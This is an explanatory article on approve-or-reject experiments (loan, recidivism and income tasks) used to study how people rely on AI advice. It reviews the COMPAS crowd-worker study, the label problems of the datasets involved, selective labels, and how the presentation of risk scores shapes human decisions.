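# Approve-or-reject tasks in experiments on human reliance on AI advice

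## What these experiments look like and where they came from

In an approve-or-reject task, a participant reads a short description of a person, such as a loan applicant, a criminal defendant or a job candidate, and makes one of two decisions about that person. Researchers in psychology and computer science use these tasks, usually with a recommendation from an AI system attached, to learn when people follow advice from machines and when they ignore it. Most participants are members of the public who sign up online. The descriptions usually come from real court or lending records of cases that ended before the experiment began.

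### One trial of a loan task

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, ran a typical version with 306 people. The participant sees a profile of someone who has asked for a loan. It consists of a table of eleven facts, including the applicant's income, the size of the loan and whether the applicant has a credit history, and a paragraph that repeats them in prose. The participant clicks "Credit Worthy" or "Not Credit Worthy", states how confident they are, and names the three facts that most influenced the decision. The AI's verdict on the same applicant then appears, and the participant can keep or change the first decision. Each participant judges ten applicants this way. Many experiments of this type pay a bonus at the end to participants who got enough cases right.

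The AI advice is the AI's verdict, which may come from a working model or from a script the researchers wrote. The loan task has a sequential design because the participant decides alone before seeing the advice. In a concurrent design, the participant sees the profile and the advice together and decides once. The correct answer is what the dataset records for that applicant, either what later happened or what somebody decided at the time. The researchers score both the participant and the AI against it.

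Reliance means following the AI's advice when making a decision. It differs from trust, an attitude that researchers usually try to measure with a questionnaire. A participant who follows wrong advice over-relies on the AI, and one who rejects right advice under-relies on it. Appropriate reliance is the skill of telling right advice from wrong and following only the right advice.

He and colleagues' results show why the field needs all of these terms. Their AI was right in 70% of cases, while participants' final decisions were right in 64.5%, so anyone who had copied the AI would have beaten the average participant. The group that saw only the advice switched to it 31% of the time when it contradicted their first decision. Four other groups could also explore explanations of the advice, in one case by chatting with an assistant built on the language model GPT-4, and they switched 57% or 58%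 of the time. Reliance was nearly twice as high in these groups, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and many of the extra switches were to wrong answers.

### Two older lines of research

Psychologists were comparing human judgments with formulas long before such formulas were called AI. The earliest case known to Grove and Meehl (*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, 1996) dates from 1928, when the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 offenders by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. For each offender, Burgess took 21 facts, such as age, offense and earlier convictions, and counted how many were favorable or unfavorable to success on parole. Three prison psychiatrists also gave their opinions. They were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed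 but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizable share of cases undecided.

This tradition began with Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. "Clinical" means that a person weighs the facts in their head, and "statistical" means that a fixed rule combines them. Meehl found about twenty studies that had tried both methods on the same problem. After a later correction to one study, the clinicians were not more accurate in any of them. In 1996, Grove and Meehl reported on 136 studies of topics including medical diagnosis, success in training, parole violation and bankruptcy. The statistical method was clearly more accurate in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the clinicians were more accurate in 8.

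To make the comparison fair, Grove and Meehl left out studies in which the two methods had judged different people, and many in which the clinicians could decline to answer but the formula could not. Approve-or-reject experiments follow much the same rules. The person and the machine judge the same cases, neither may abstain, and the recorded outcome determines which was right. The older studies treated the clinician and the formula as rivals and did not examine how people use advice. Grove and Meehl objected when practitioners said that they used both, because somebody still has to choose when the two disagree. Experiments on reliance study how people make that choice.

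The method for studying reliance on AI advice came from research on advice between people. Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, introduced what psychologists now call the judge-advisor system. In the usual version, the "judge", who has to decide, makes an estimate, sees an advisor's estimate, and then may revise. Typical questions are what year the Suez Canal opened or how much a person in a photograph weighs. The further the second estimate moves toward the advisor's, the more the judge has used the advice. Researchers later put AI systems in the advisor's place, as *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes.

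People in these experiments tend to discount advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. When nothing marked the advisor as good or bad, participants moved 37% of the way toward the advice. Someone who guessed 1850 for the canal and then saw an advisor's guess of 1870 would settle on about 1857. The figure rose to 48% when a description suggested that the advisor was good, and fell to 32% when it suggested that the advisor was poor. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* cites earlier work which found that people make more use of advice they have paid for than of free advice of the same quality.

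The sequential loan task is a judge-advisor experiment in which participants choose between two answers instead of estimating a number. A participant who is 90% sure of approving an applicant, reads that the AI would reject, and ends up 55% sure still clicks "Credit Worthy". In the record of decisions, that participant looks the same as one who never read the advice. One use of the confidence ratings that He and colleagues collected at both stages is to detect these changes in confidence that don't change the decision.

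### The 2018 recidivism study

The best-known experiment in this format, reported in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018), tested whether ordinary people without AI advice could predict reoffending as well as COMPAS. COMPAS is a commercial program that gives courts a risk score for each defendant, which is an estimate of how likely a bad outcome is. It had by then assessed more than a million offenders, according to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

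Dressel and Farid drew 1,000 defendants at random from 7,214 people who had faced charges in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and divided them into sets of fifty. They recruited 400 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and each person judged one set. Each profile was a short paragraph giving the defendant's sex, age, current charge and its seriousness, adult criminal record, and juvenile felonies and misdemeanors. Below it was the question "Do you think this defendant will commit a crime within 2 years?" *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (Mallari, Inkpen and colleagues, 2020), which later repeated the experiment, describes the procedure in detail.

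After each yes or no, the worker saw a running score and received outcome feedback, meaning they learned whether their answer matched what actually happened. Workers earned $1 for finishing and another $5 if they got at least 65% of the defendants right. Three trick questions caught people who were not reading. One gave California's nickname and then asked whether the state had one.

The workers were right 62% of the time on average, against 65% for COMPAS. As Bansak (2018) points out in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, individual accuracy ranged from 38% to 80%. Dressel and Farid therefore based their main comparison on the majority vote of the twenty workers who judged each defendant. The majority was right 67% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from the program's 65.2%. A second group of workers who also saw the defendant's race did about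 equally well. Others have reproduced the basic result. Mallari and colleagues showed the same defendants to new workers, who were right 61.7% of the time, compared with 62.3% in the original data scored the same way. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, also reproduced the result before showing that it fails under other conditions.

The result's implications for risk scores are more doubtful. Dressel and Farid emphasized the contrast between their short profiles and the 137 pieces of information in COMPAS. Equivant, which makes the program, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 describe a defendant's needs and are not used to predict risk. Bansak raised a more fundamental objection to the yes-or-no format itself. Courts use graded scores, not just a division into two groups, and a score is useful if, for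 example, about 30% of defendants with a predicted risk of 30% reoffend. Bansak treated the share of workers who answered yes as the crowd's estimate of risk and compared it with the estimates of two statistical models that used the same seven facts. The models' estimates were much closer to the actual outcomes, while the crowd's were too extreme, with too many defendants near 0% or 100%. Bansak found at best suggestive evidence that the models' yes-or-no predictions were more accurate. Two forecasters can therefore have similar accuracy in an approve-or-reject task and still differ in a way that would matter to a court.

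The study still became a model for others. Its tie between people and a formula was not new, since Grove and Meehl had already counted 64. But the people in the older studies included psychiatrists, social workers and parole board members, who in most cases had more information than the formula. This study compared anonymous internet workers, who were given a few lines of text, with a product in daily use on real defendants. Newspapers reported that random people did as well as the courts' software. Dartmouth's repository now lists 698 citations of the study.

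The study was also easy to copy. Dressel and Farid put their data online, and 20,000 judgments had cost them roughly $400 in fixed fees plus bonuses. Once it was clear that untrained people could do the task about as well as the software, the natural next step was to show them a risk score and see how they responded. *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2020) summarizes experiments that did this in 2019 with profiles of defendants and loan applicants.

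### Why researchers choose the task

He et al. explain why they chose a loan decision task, which is unusual. Taking the AI's advice on a loan has a clear risk and benefit, most people know roughly what a lender looks for, and earlier experiments had used the same task. The last reason matters because a new result is easier to interpret next to old ones from the same setting.

These tasks are also practical to run. The records include outcomes, so researchers can mark every answer without asking an expert panel for the right one. Participants need a page of instructions and perhaps a practice case. A profile takes well under a minute to read, so one person can make ten, or even fifty, decisions in a sitting. Mallari and colleagues expected fifty profiles to take ten minutes. Because there are only two possible answers, researchers can easily tell whether a participant who disagreed with the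 AI switched to its answer. Reliance is much harder to score when, for example, a doctor reads an AI's report and then orders another test.

AI advice can also be useful in this task. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, distinguish between tasks in which AI imitates what people already do well, such as recognizing a horse in a picture, and tasks in which it may find patterns that people miss. Participants hardly need advice on the first kind, and their mistakes may only show that they were not paying attention. Predicting whether a stranger will repay a loan is a task of the second kind, and people do it badly enough to have a reason to consider the AI's advice.

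The standard survey of the field, by Lai and colleagues, describes the design of over 100 papers according to its abstract, or over 80 by the stricter count in its methods section. Most are from computer science conferences between 2018 and 2021. Almost every domain in the survey includes decisions about people, alongside quite different tasks.

| Domain | Decisions or predictions about a person | Other tasks |
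|---|---|---|
| Law and public services | Rearrest, outcome of bail, risk of child maltreatment | |
| Finance and business | Loan approval, loan risk, income above $50,000 | House prices, sales forecasts |
| Education | Admission, dropping out, exam grades | Law school test questions |
| Work | Promotion, occupation | Scheduling meetings, sorting email |
| Medicine | Diagnosis, progress after a stroke | Searching for similar cancer images |
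| Leisure and invented tasks | Whether one person would date another | Chess, music, the food preferences of aliens |

Eleven of the listed papers use tasks about reoffending or bail, the most common subject, and four use tasks about loans. Lai and colleagues attribute this largely to researchers choosing decisions for which somebody has published a dataset. Few experiments covered hiring, despite considerable public worry about AI being used for it, because there was little data to build a task from. In their survey, Lai and colleagues also found that authors often gave no reason for their choice of task, and that experts seldom took part even where the real decision calls for expertise.

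That last finding is hard to reconcile with the other attraction of these tasks, which is that they sound important. An experiment on bail or credit bears on a public argument about AI, while one on guessing a stranger's weight does not. Lai and colleagues class law and finance as high-stakes domains, and for the defendant or the applicant they are. But the consequences of a decision can differ for the person who makes it and the person it is about. A judge who misreads a defendant may jail someone who would have done no harm, or release someone who then hurts another person. A crowd worker who misreads the same defendant only becomes slightly less likely to earn a $5 bonus, and the bonus treats both mistakes as equal. The defendant's two years ended long ago, so the worker's answer can't change them. Green and Chen, who have run such experiments themselves, call them "no substitute" for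 studying the decisions where they are made. It is therefore an open question how much the behavior of people with so little to lose can reveal about people whose decisions put others in jail or refuse them credit.

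## The profiles and the answer that counts as correct

Every profile in an approve-or-reject task starts as a row in a dataset. Researchers present some of the columns as a table or a short paragraph and use a hidden column, which records how the case turned out, as the correct answer. Although the tasks look similar, that column may record an arrest, an unpaid loan, an income, or only a lender's past decision.

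### Where the profiles come from

Five datasets recur in this research. For each one, the table lists the facts that participants saw in a typical experiment and the record that researchers used to mark their answers.

| Dataset | Facts in the profile | Correct answer | Age of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS records, Broward County | Sex, age, sometimes race, current charge and its seriousness, adult and juvenile record | New arrest within two years | Scores from 2013 and 2014, arrests to March 2016 |
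| US Justice Department felony records | Age, sex, race, type of offense, earlier arrests and convictions, any missed court date in the past | New arrest or missed court date before trial | 1990 to 2009 |
| LendingClub loans | Income, credit score, home ownership; the loan's size, interest rate, length and monthly payment | Default | 2015 in one experiment, 2007 to 2018 in another |
| 614-row loan prediction set | Sex, marital status, dependents, education, self-employment, two incomes, loan size and length, credit history, type of area | Approval by a lender | No dates |
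| Census income data | Sex, age, education, marital status, occupation, type of work, weekly hours | Income above $50,000 | 1994 |

The COMPAS records became public in 2016, when the news organization ProPublica obtained the scores of Broward County defendants and matched them to court records by name and date of birth (*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, 2022). The matched records show whether the police arrested a defendant again, but Dressel and Farid asked their workers whether the defendant would commit another crime. A worker who correctly expects a defendant to reoffend is therefore marked wrong if the defendant is never caught. Tan, Adebayo and colleagues also point out in *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (2018) that heavier policing of poorer neighborhoods may lead to more arrests there.

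The file also contains too many reoffenders. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, traced this to how ProPublica selected cases. It kept people who did not reoffend only if it could follow them for two full years, but it kept people who reoffended no matter how late they had entered the data. Removing the 998 extra reoffenders lowers the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. It hardly changes the measured accuracy of COMPAS, but it lowers the chance that a defendant with a high score reoffended. Dressel and Farid drew their defendants from this file, so their workers probably saw more reoffenders than they should have.

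Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, built their own risk models from the felony and LendingClub data and chose 300 cases of each kind to show to participants. The loans were a simple random sample. To protect privacy, a defendant's profile could appear only if at least two other people in the full dataset shared all the displayed facts. The resulting sample was younger than released defendants in general (27.7 years old on average, against 30.8) and more often male (86% against 77%). The rule also excluded anyone with a rare combination of these facts. A statistical model has the least data on such people, so human judgment may add the most in their cases.

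Green and Chen started with 421,095 loans from 2015 and kept the 206,913 that borrowers had either repaid or defaulted on. About three in ten of the loans they kept had a five-year term. A five-year loan from 2015 runs until 2020, so a borrower who was paying on schedule in 2019 had no outcome yet and was excluded. The five-year borrowers who remained had all repaid early or defaulted. The profile also showed the interest rate, which gave participants some indication of the lender's own risk estimate, because lenders usually charge riskier borrowers more.

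Some researchers select cases to suit their question. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, used a model that was right about 83% of the time on loans it had not seen before. For the eight loans in their main session, they picked five that the model got right and three that it got wrong (62.5% accuracy), so that there would be enough errors to see whether people followed them. Half of the eight loans were approvals, compared with 69% in the full dataset. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, kept the original proportions when they drew 50 cases for each task.

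Tsuchiya and Baba's tasks included the census income task. They told their participants, workers on the Japanese platform Lancers, that the profiles reflected the United States around 1994. A salary of $50,000 was worth more than twice as much then as it is now, so anyone who relied on present-day pay would misjudge the profiles. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) used census data from 2018 instead. Nobody approves or rejects anything in an income task, but it belongs with the others because the format is the same.

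### A loan dataset without repayments

The loan tasks used by He and colleagues and by Cau and Spano both come from the 614-row set. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) also uses this set and cites eight earlier works on AI-assisted decisions that did the same.

The data come from a programming contest on the website Analytics Vidhya. *Loan Approval Prediction Machine Learning* (Vedansh, 2022) explains the premise, in which a company called Dream Housing Finance wants to automate its checks on home loan applicants. Contestants have to predict a column named "Loan Status", which is "Yes" if the loan was approved and "No" if it was not. OpenML's *Loan-Predication* (2022), an entry for the same data in a public catalogue, lists every field, and none records whether anyone repaid a loan. The 614 rows contain 422 approvals and 192 rejections, and 134 rows have at least one missing value. The catalogue's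 description begins by presenting the data as a taste of work with insurance companies, which gives little confidence in their origin.

A "correct" answer in this task is therefore one that agrees with a past lender's decision. If the lender turned down a self-employed widow who would have repaid every installment, a participant who approves her is wrong and an AI that advises rejection is right. The 70% accuracy of He and colleagues' AI is its rate of agreement with the lender, even though their "Credit Worthy" button makes the question sound as if it were about the applicant.

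A model trained on such labels learns to imitate the lender, including any prejudice the lender had. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) argues that biased data do not always produce a biased algorithm, but that they can in some cases, including when the algorithm is trained on human decisions. The profiles in the 614-row set include sex and marital status, so a prejudiced lender could have based decisions on them.

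The finding by He and colleagues that explanations led to more switching holds whatever the labels mean, because it only requires comparing a participant's answers with the AI's. Claims about over-reliance, appropriate reliance or better lending, however, require correct labels. For those claims, the 614-row set can show at most how well people and AI reproduce one lender's decisions.

Researchers can use real outcomes. The loan task in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) uses 255,347 loan records, each with 18 facts about the borrower and loan. Each record also has a label for whether the borrower defaulted, which can happen only after a loan is granted.

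### People with no recorded outcome

Green and Chen's felony data show how large the resulting gap can be. The Justice Department's file covers 151,461 defendants in 40 of the 75 most populous US counties. Green and Chen removed incomplete records, minors, people whose recorded race was neither Black nor white, and everyone the courts had kept in jail until trial. That left 47,141 people, less than a third of the original file. They had to drop the jailed defendants because nobody can know whether those people would have returned to court if released.

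This is the selective labels problem, in which outcomes exist only for people whom somebody chose to release or approve. It is also common outside the courts. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that banks never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives a child welfare example, in which some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, appear only for families that an agency decided to investigate. The 614-row set avoids the problem only because its label is the decision itself, which every applicant received.

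Leaving out jailed defendants lets researchers score every answer, even when the participant would have jailed the person, because everyone in the sample was released. But it also makes the results harder to apply to a court. A judge has to decide about all defendants, including those whom an earlier judge found worrying enough to jail, and participants never see these defendants. Courts also release many defendants only on conditions, such as a cash bond or electronic monitoring. The defendants' good behavior may be partly due to those conditions, which the profile leaves out.

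The gap affects the AI advice as well. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), a model trained on selected cases estimates something different from what its users want to know. Users want to know how likely a person with a given set of facts is to reoffend, but the model estimates this only for people whom a judge has already found fit for release.

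The two answers can differ widely when judges know things that are not in the record. Suppose 100 defendants have identical profiles. A judge releases the 60 who have a relative in the courtroom or a job, neither of which the file mentions, and 15 of them reoffend. If the other 40 had been released, 20 of them would have reoffended. The true risk for this profile is 35%, but a model trained on the released defendants will estimate 25%. Testing it on more released defendants will seem to confirm that estimate, because judges selected them in the same way.

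Statisticians can only partly correct for this. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when the judge sees more than the algorithm, the data can only narrow down how well an algorithm could do. To get an exact answer, researchers have to assume, among other things, that release was unrelated to the outcome among people with the same recorded facts. The invented judge above violates that assumption. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, partly avoided the problem by randomly selecting the cases in which the judge saw a risk score.

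### When the person and the model have the same facts

A judge at a real hearing sees the defendant, listens to the lawyers and may learn things that no dataset contains. A participant in an experiment usually has only the profile, and the model often receives all the same information. In Green and Chen's 2019 loan task, the profile listed the seven facts that the model used. In their pretrial task, the model used five facts, and participants saw those five plus race and sex. Green and Chen left race and sex out of the model because developers of risk scores usually do, and included them in the profile because judges can see them. When asked afterwards how they had made their predictions, 4.4% of participants said that they had considered race and 2.2% said that they had deliberately ignored it.

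This leaves people little to contribute. The model has learned from many thousands of cases how much weight to give each fact. A participant with the same facts can improve on it only by weighing them better or by using general knowledge, such as what a certain charge tends to involve. Longer profiles don't solve the problem if the model gets them too. Lin and colleagues found that statistical models outperformed people when both had more facts. When participants in such a task do worse than the AI, or add nothing to it, the task's design is part of the reason.

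Tan and colleagues looked in Dressel and Farid's data for anything human judgment could add to COMPAS. For each defendant, they converted the workers' yes-or-no answers into a risk score on COMPAS's ten-point scale, then compared both scores with whether the defendant reoffended.

| Who was right about the defendant | Share of defendants |
|---|---|
| Both COMPAS and the workers | 49.0% |
| Only COMPAS | 16.2% |
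| Only the workers | 15.9% |
| Neither | 18.9% |

Anyone who always knew whether to believe the workers or COMPAS would judge 81% of defendants correctly, compared with about 65% for either alone. The workers were better at identifying people who went on to reoffend, and COMPAS was better at identifying those who did not.

Tan and colleagues tried to exploit this by training hybrid models on both scores and the facts in the profile. They focused on the 32% of defendants about whom the scores disagreed, and measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. Guessing gives 0.5. On these difficult cases, COMPAS alone reached 0.49 and the human score 0.56. The best hybrid reached 0.60, compared with 0.59 for a model that used the profile and the human score without COMPAS. Adding COMPAS therefore made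 no detectable difference, since each figure has a margin of error of about 0.07.

The likely explanation is that the workers and COMPAS relied on the same information. Both scores depended mostly on the number of earlier offenses and on age. Defendants about whom they disagreed, or about whom both were wrong, were similar in age and record to the rest, so nothing in the profile indicated which score to trust. Tan and colleagues also mention unreliable arrest data, workers without expertise and a small sample. The small sample is a serious limit because, with margins this wide, a modest gain could go undetected. The workers had also never seen a COMPAS score, so the study measured how much information the two scores contained together, not how well a person would combine them.

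Later work has focused on private information. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) credits Hemmer and colleagues with identifying two sources of gains from teamwork: one side knows something the other does not, or one side is better at some part of the task. Experiments remove the first source almost entirely when the profile contains the same facts as the model uses. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) offers a way to measure how much useful information each side's decisions contain that the other has not used. Researchers could use such a measure to check whether a task leaves participants anything to add before recruiting them.

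Tan and colleagues cite earlier research in which doctors and judges made worse decisions because of how they responded to information that only they had. Giving participants only a short profile prevents that mistake, but it also means that these experiments cannot test a common argument for leaving the final decision to a person, that the person may notice something the model was never given.

### Predicting an outcome and deciding about a person

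A judge who thinks a defendant has a 40% chance of missing trial has made a prediction. The decision whether to jail the defendant also depends on how much the judge values the defendant's liberty. Participants in the COMPAS task make only a prediction. In loan tasks, participants often make a decision, but researchers mark it right or wrong as if it were a prediction.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) divided a decision into two steps. A person first turns the facts about someone into a perceived risk, then weighs that risk against other considerations. Green and Chen suspected that seeing a risk score would make people give risk more weight in the second step, whereas supporters of risk scores usually assume that a score improves only the first.

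This is hard to test because asking participants how risky somebody seems draws their attention to risk. Green and Chen therefore gave the two steps to different people. They analyzed the answers of 2,140 members of the public, recruited through Mechanical Turk in May 2020. About half judged defendants awaiting trial, and the others judged applicants for government home improvement loans, which are meant for people with low incomes who cannot get affordable credit from banks. The defendants' profiles came from the felony data and the loan applicants' from LendingClub. Within each setting, a quarter of the participants estimated the risk of 40 people, and the rest made yes-or-no decisions about 30. Half of each group also saw a risk score, given as a percentage with no recommendation.

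For each profile, the average estimate in the prediction group stood in for the risk that the decision group perceived. Estimates made with the score went with decisions made with the score, and the same without it. Green and Chen then fitted this equation, leaving aside terms for differences between participants and between profiles:

log-odds of jailing or rejecting = a + b × perceived risk + c × score shown + d × (perceived risk × score shown)

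"Score shown" is 1 for participants who saw the score and 0 for the others. If the score changes only people's estimates, c and d are zero, and people make the same decision at the same perceived risk whether or not they saw the score. A positive c means people who see the score are harsher at every level of risk. A positive d means their decisions respond more sharply to increases in risk.

The score improved the quality of the estimates from 0.72 to 0.75 for defendants and from 0.75 to 0.83 for loans, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 is perfect. The score also changed the decisions in ways that the estimates do not explain.

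With defendants, d was positive. At a perceived risk of 30%, participants who saw the score were 6.3 percentage points less likely to jail the person, and at 60% they were 8.7 points more likely to. Black defendants had higher perceived risks on average, so they benefited less from the leniency at low risk. To isolate this effect, Green and Chen simulated decisions with and without the change in how people acted on risk. The change lowered the detention rate by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 for Black defendants, and so widened the racial gap from 5.6 to 7.5 points.

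With loans, the score cut the average perceived risk from 38.5% to 24.3%, yet participants rejected about as many applicants as before because they had become more cautious. Participants without the score had an 8.7% chance of rejecting an applicant whose risk they perceived as 30%, compared with 18.8% for those who saw it. In the simulation, better estimates alone would have lowered the rejection rate from 22.2% to 14.9%, but the added caution raised it to 23.2%. Green and Chen report this increase of 8.3 percentage points as an 8.3% reduction in government aid. Participants did not seem to notice that they had become more cautious. Those who had seen the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk.

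The weak point is the proxy for perceived risk. People who saw a percentage on the screen and had to give one themselves may have moved toward the displayed figure more than people who only had to click "approve" or "reject". If so, the decision group's perceived risk fell by less than the estimates suggest, and some of the apparent caution on loans is under-reliance on the score. Green and Chen acknowledge that they could not measure the decision group's perceptions directly, and call their average a reasonable proxy. The finding that better estimates did not lead to more approvals doesn't depend on this proxy.

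Marking only accuracy would have missed most of this. The score improved people's risk estimates in both settings, but it only slightly changed how often their decisions matched outcomes. That accuracy rose from 56.7% to 58.4% with defendants and fell from 72.2% to 70.5% with loans. Neither measure would have revealed the wider racial gap, and the loan result could easily have been mistaken for a failure to use good advice. Green and Chen put "accuracy" in quotation marks when they apply it to decisions. Someone who approves a loan for a poor family despite a 40% risk of default may have decided that the chance is worth taking, and a later default does not prove them wrong.

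## The AI advice: accuracy, timing and form

Once researchers have profiles and correct answers, they decide where the AI advice comes from, how often it is wrong and about whom, whether participants see it before or after answering, and whether it is a verdict, a percentage or a conversation. Because of these choices, two experiments with the same loan applicants can measure different things.

### Working models and scripts

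Green and Chen used working models in their 2019 experiment on defendants and loans, training each on part of the data and applying it to people from the rest. They wanted models like those already in use, even if better ones were possible. Their models had an AUC of 0.66 for defendants, comparable to COMPAS, and 0.71 for loans, where guessing gives 0.5. A working model makes realistic mistakes, and researchers can compute which facts produced each score instead of inventing reasons.

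Every participant gets the same wrong advice about the same defendants. The model will probably wrongly predict a rearrest for a defendant with a long record who never reoffends, but most participants would make the same mistake without advice. When they all predict a rearrest, it is hard to tell how much of the error is due to the model.

Researchers can script the AI's verdicts instead of taking them from a model. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) ran a sequential loan task with 281 people and ten applicants from the 614-row set. They fixed the AI's accuracy at 75%, which in practice meant seven right verdicts out of ten. For every applicant, they report that some participants made mistakes by following wrong advice and others by rejecting right advice. Because there were only two possible answers, both kinds of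 mistake can occur for the same applicant only if participants saw different verdicts, so the verdicts cannot all have come from one fixed model.

This lets researchers compare right and wrong advice about the same person. For one of the easiest applicants, 83% of final answers were right, and 79% of the mistakes came from following wrong advice. For one of the hardest, only 16% were right, and 66% of the mistakes came from rejecting right advice.

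A script can also produce mistakes that no trained model would make, such as rejecting an applicant with an excellent record. Participants may then become suspicious sooner than they would with a real AI. Researchers who script the verdicts may have to make up the explanations too, as in a maze-solving experiment that Cau and Spano describe.

### How often the advice is wrong, and about whom

Participants have little reason to consider advice that is worse than their own judgment, and an experiment cannot detect over-reliance if the advice is never wrong. In 2023, He and colleagues first asked 20 people to judge their ten applicants without advice. These people were right 43% of the time, which is below chance, because the set included many applicants who had also been difficult for a simple statistical model. He and colleagues set the AI's accuracy at 75% because participants would have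 had less reason to hesitate at 90% or 95%. Tsuchiya and Baba used AI advisers that were right in 35 of 50 cases (70%), while participants' first answers were right 64% of the time.

A good model makes few mistakes in a random sample of ten cases, so researchers often deliberately include more cases that it gets wrong. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) used a model that was 85% accurate at deciding which LendingClub borrowers to fund. For the pilot study with 121 people, the researchers chose twelve loans, including four that the model got wrong. It wrongly recommended funding two of these and wrongly advised against funding the other two.

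They also point out that the more often people follow the advice, the less their own judgment can affect their accuracy. A participant who follows this AI on eleven of the twelve loans will get either seven or nine right, depending on whether the one rejected verdict was correct. Someone who follows it on eight loans could get anywhere from four to twelve right. In the experiment, accuracy was between 65.5% and 66.9% in all three groups, almost the same as the AI's 66.7%. Participants rejected wrong advice at a higher rate than right advice, but there were more right verdicts to reject, which canceled out the benefit.

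Choosing cases by hand can also make a sensible habit look like a mistake. Cau and Spano told participants how confident the AI was in each verdict, and chose four loans with high confidence and four with low. The AI was right on two of the high-confidence loans and three of the low-confidence ones. Participants relied more on the high-confidence verdicts, which is reasonable if confidence is a sign of accuracy, but here it was not. They also read the model's usual accuracy, which was well above its accuracy on these loans. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to displayed confidence, but it is much weaker evidence on whether they would be wrong to do so with an AI whose confidence is reliable.

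### Before or after the first answer

In a sequential design, researchers can see whether participants changed their answers after seeing the advice. In the 2023 loan task, 78% of final answers matched the participant's first answer. Almost all the changes were toward the AI's advice, because participants very rarely abandoned an answer that the AI had confirmed.

However, asking for a first answer may affect the second, because the participant has to study the profile and take a position before the advice appears. Green and Chen included this procedure partly because earlier research suggested that such structure improves decisions. They describe showing the score together with the case as typical in practice. A concurrent design is closer to that practice, but when a participant agrees with the AI, the answer doesn't show whether the advice had any effect.

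The usual solution is to compare groups. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 people to estimate the risk that defendants would miss trial or be arrested before it. Each person judged 25 defendants from a pool of 500, with or without a risk score. For each defendant, they calculated

influence = (average estimate with the score − average estimate without it) ÷ (score − average estimate without it)

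If the average risk estimate for a defendant is 30% among people who don't see the score and 40% among people who do, and the score is 50%, its influence is 10/20, or 0.5. An influence of 0 means the score made no difference, and 1 means the average estimate matched the score. Green and Chen left out 112 defendants whose score was within five points of the unaided average, because dividing by such a small gap gives unreliable results.

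This measure doesn't require participants to answer twice, but it describes groups rather than individuals. An influence of 0.5 could mean that every participant moved halfway toward the score, or that half of them copied it and the rest ignored it. The measure also requires a control group that judges the same people.

### Six ways to present a risk score

In their larger 2019 experiment, Green and Chen compared several ways of giving the same advice. After exclusions, the sample was 1,156 people who judged defendants awaiting trial and 732 who judged loans. Each saw 40 profiles from a pool of 300. They estimated the chance of a bad outcome in steps of 10%, and accurate estimates earned a larger bonus. They made no approve-or-reject decisions, so the results concern how advice affects perceived risk, the first of the two steps in a decision.

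Green and Chen assigned participants at random to one of six conditions:

- **Profile only.** There was no AI advice.
- **Plain score.** The risk score appeared with the profile.
- **Default.** The model's score was already filled in as the answer, and the participant could change it.
- **Update.** The participant made an estimate, then saw the score and estimated again.
- **Explanation.** The score came with a list of the facts that had raised or lowered it noticeably.
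- **Feedback.** The participant saw the plain score and, after each estimate, the actual outcome.

They scored each estimate as 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the person defaulted or violated the terms of release and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 30% scores 0.91 if nothing goes wrong and 0.51 if something does. To compare the conditions, Green and Chen calculated how far each one closed the gap between unaided people and the model:

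gain = (average score in the condition − average score with the profile only) ÷ (model's average score − average score with the profile only)

For the plain score in the loan task, this is (0.802 − 0.757) ÷ (0.823 − 0.757), or about 0.68.

| Condition | Defendants: average score | Defendants: gain | Loans: average score | Loans: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 0.750 | 0 | 0.757 | 0 |
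| Plain score | 0.774 | 0.464 | 0.802 | 0.682 |
| Update (final estimates) | 0.782 | 0.603 | 0.813 | 0.821 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 1 | 0.823 | 1 |

No condition matched the model's accuracy. Update was the most accurate condition in both settings and significantly better than the plain score. Default, which filled in the model's answer for people, and Explanation, which gave them a list of reasons, also improved on the profile alone, but neither differed significantly from the plain score.

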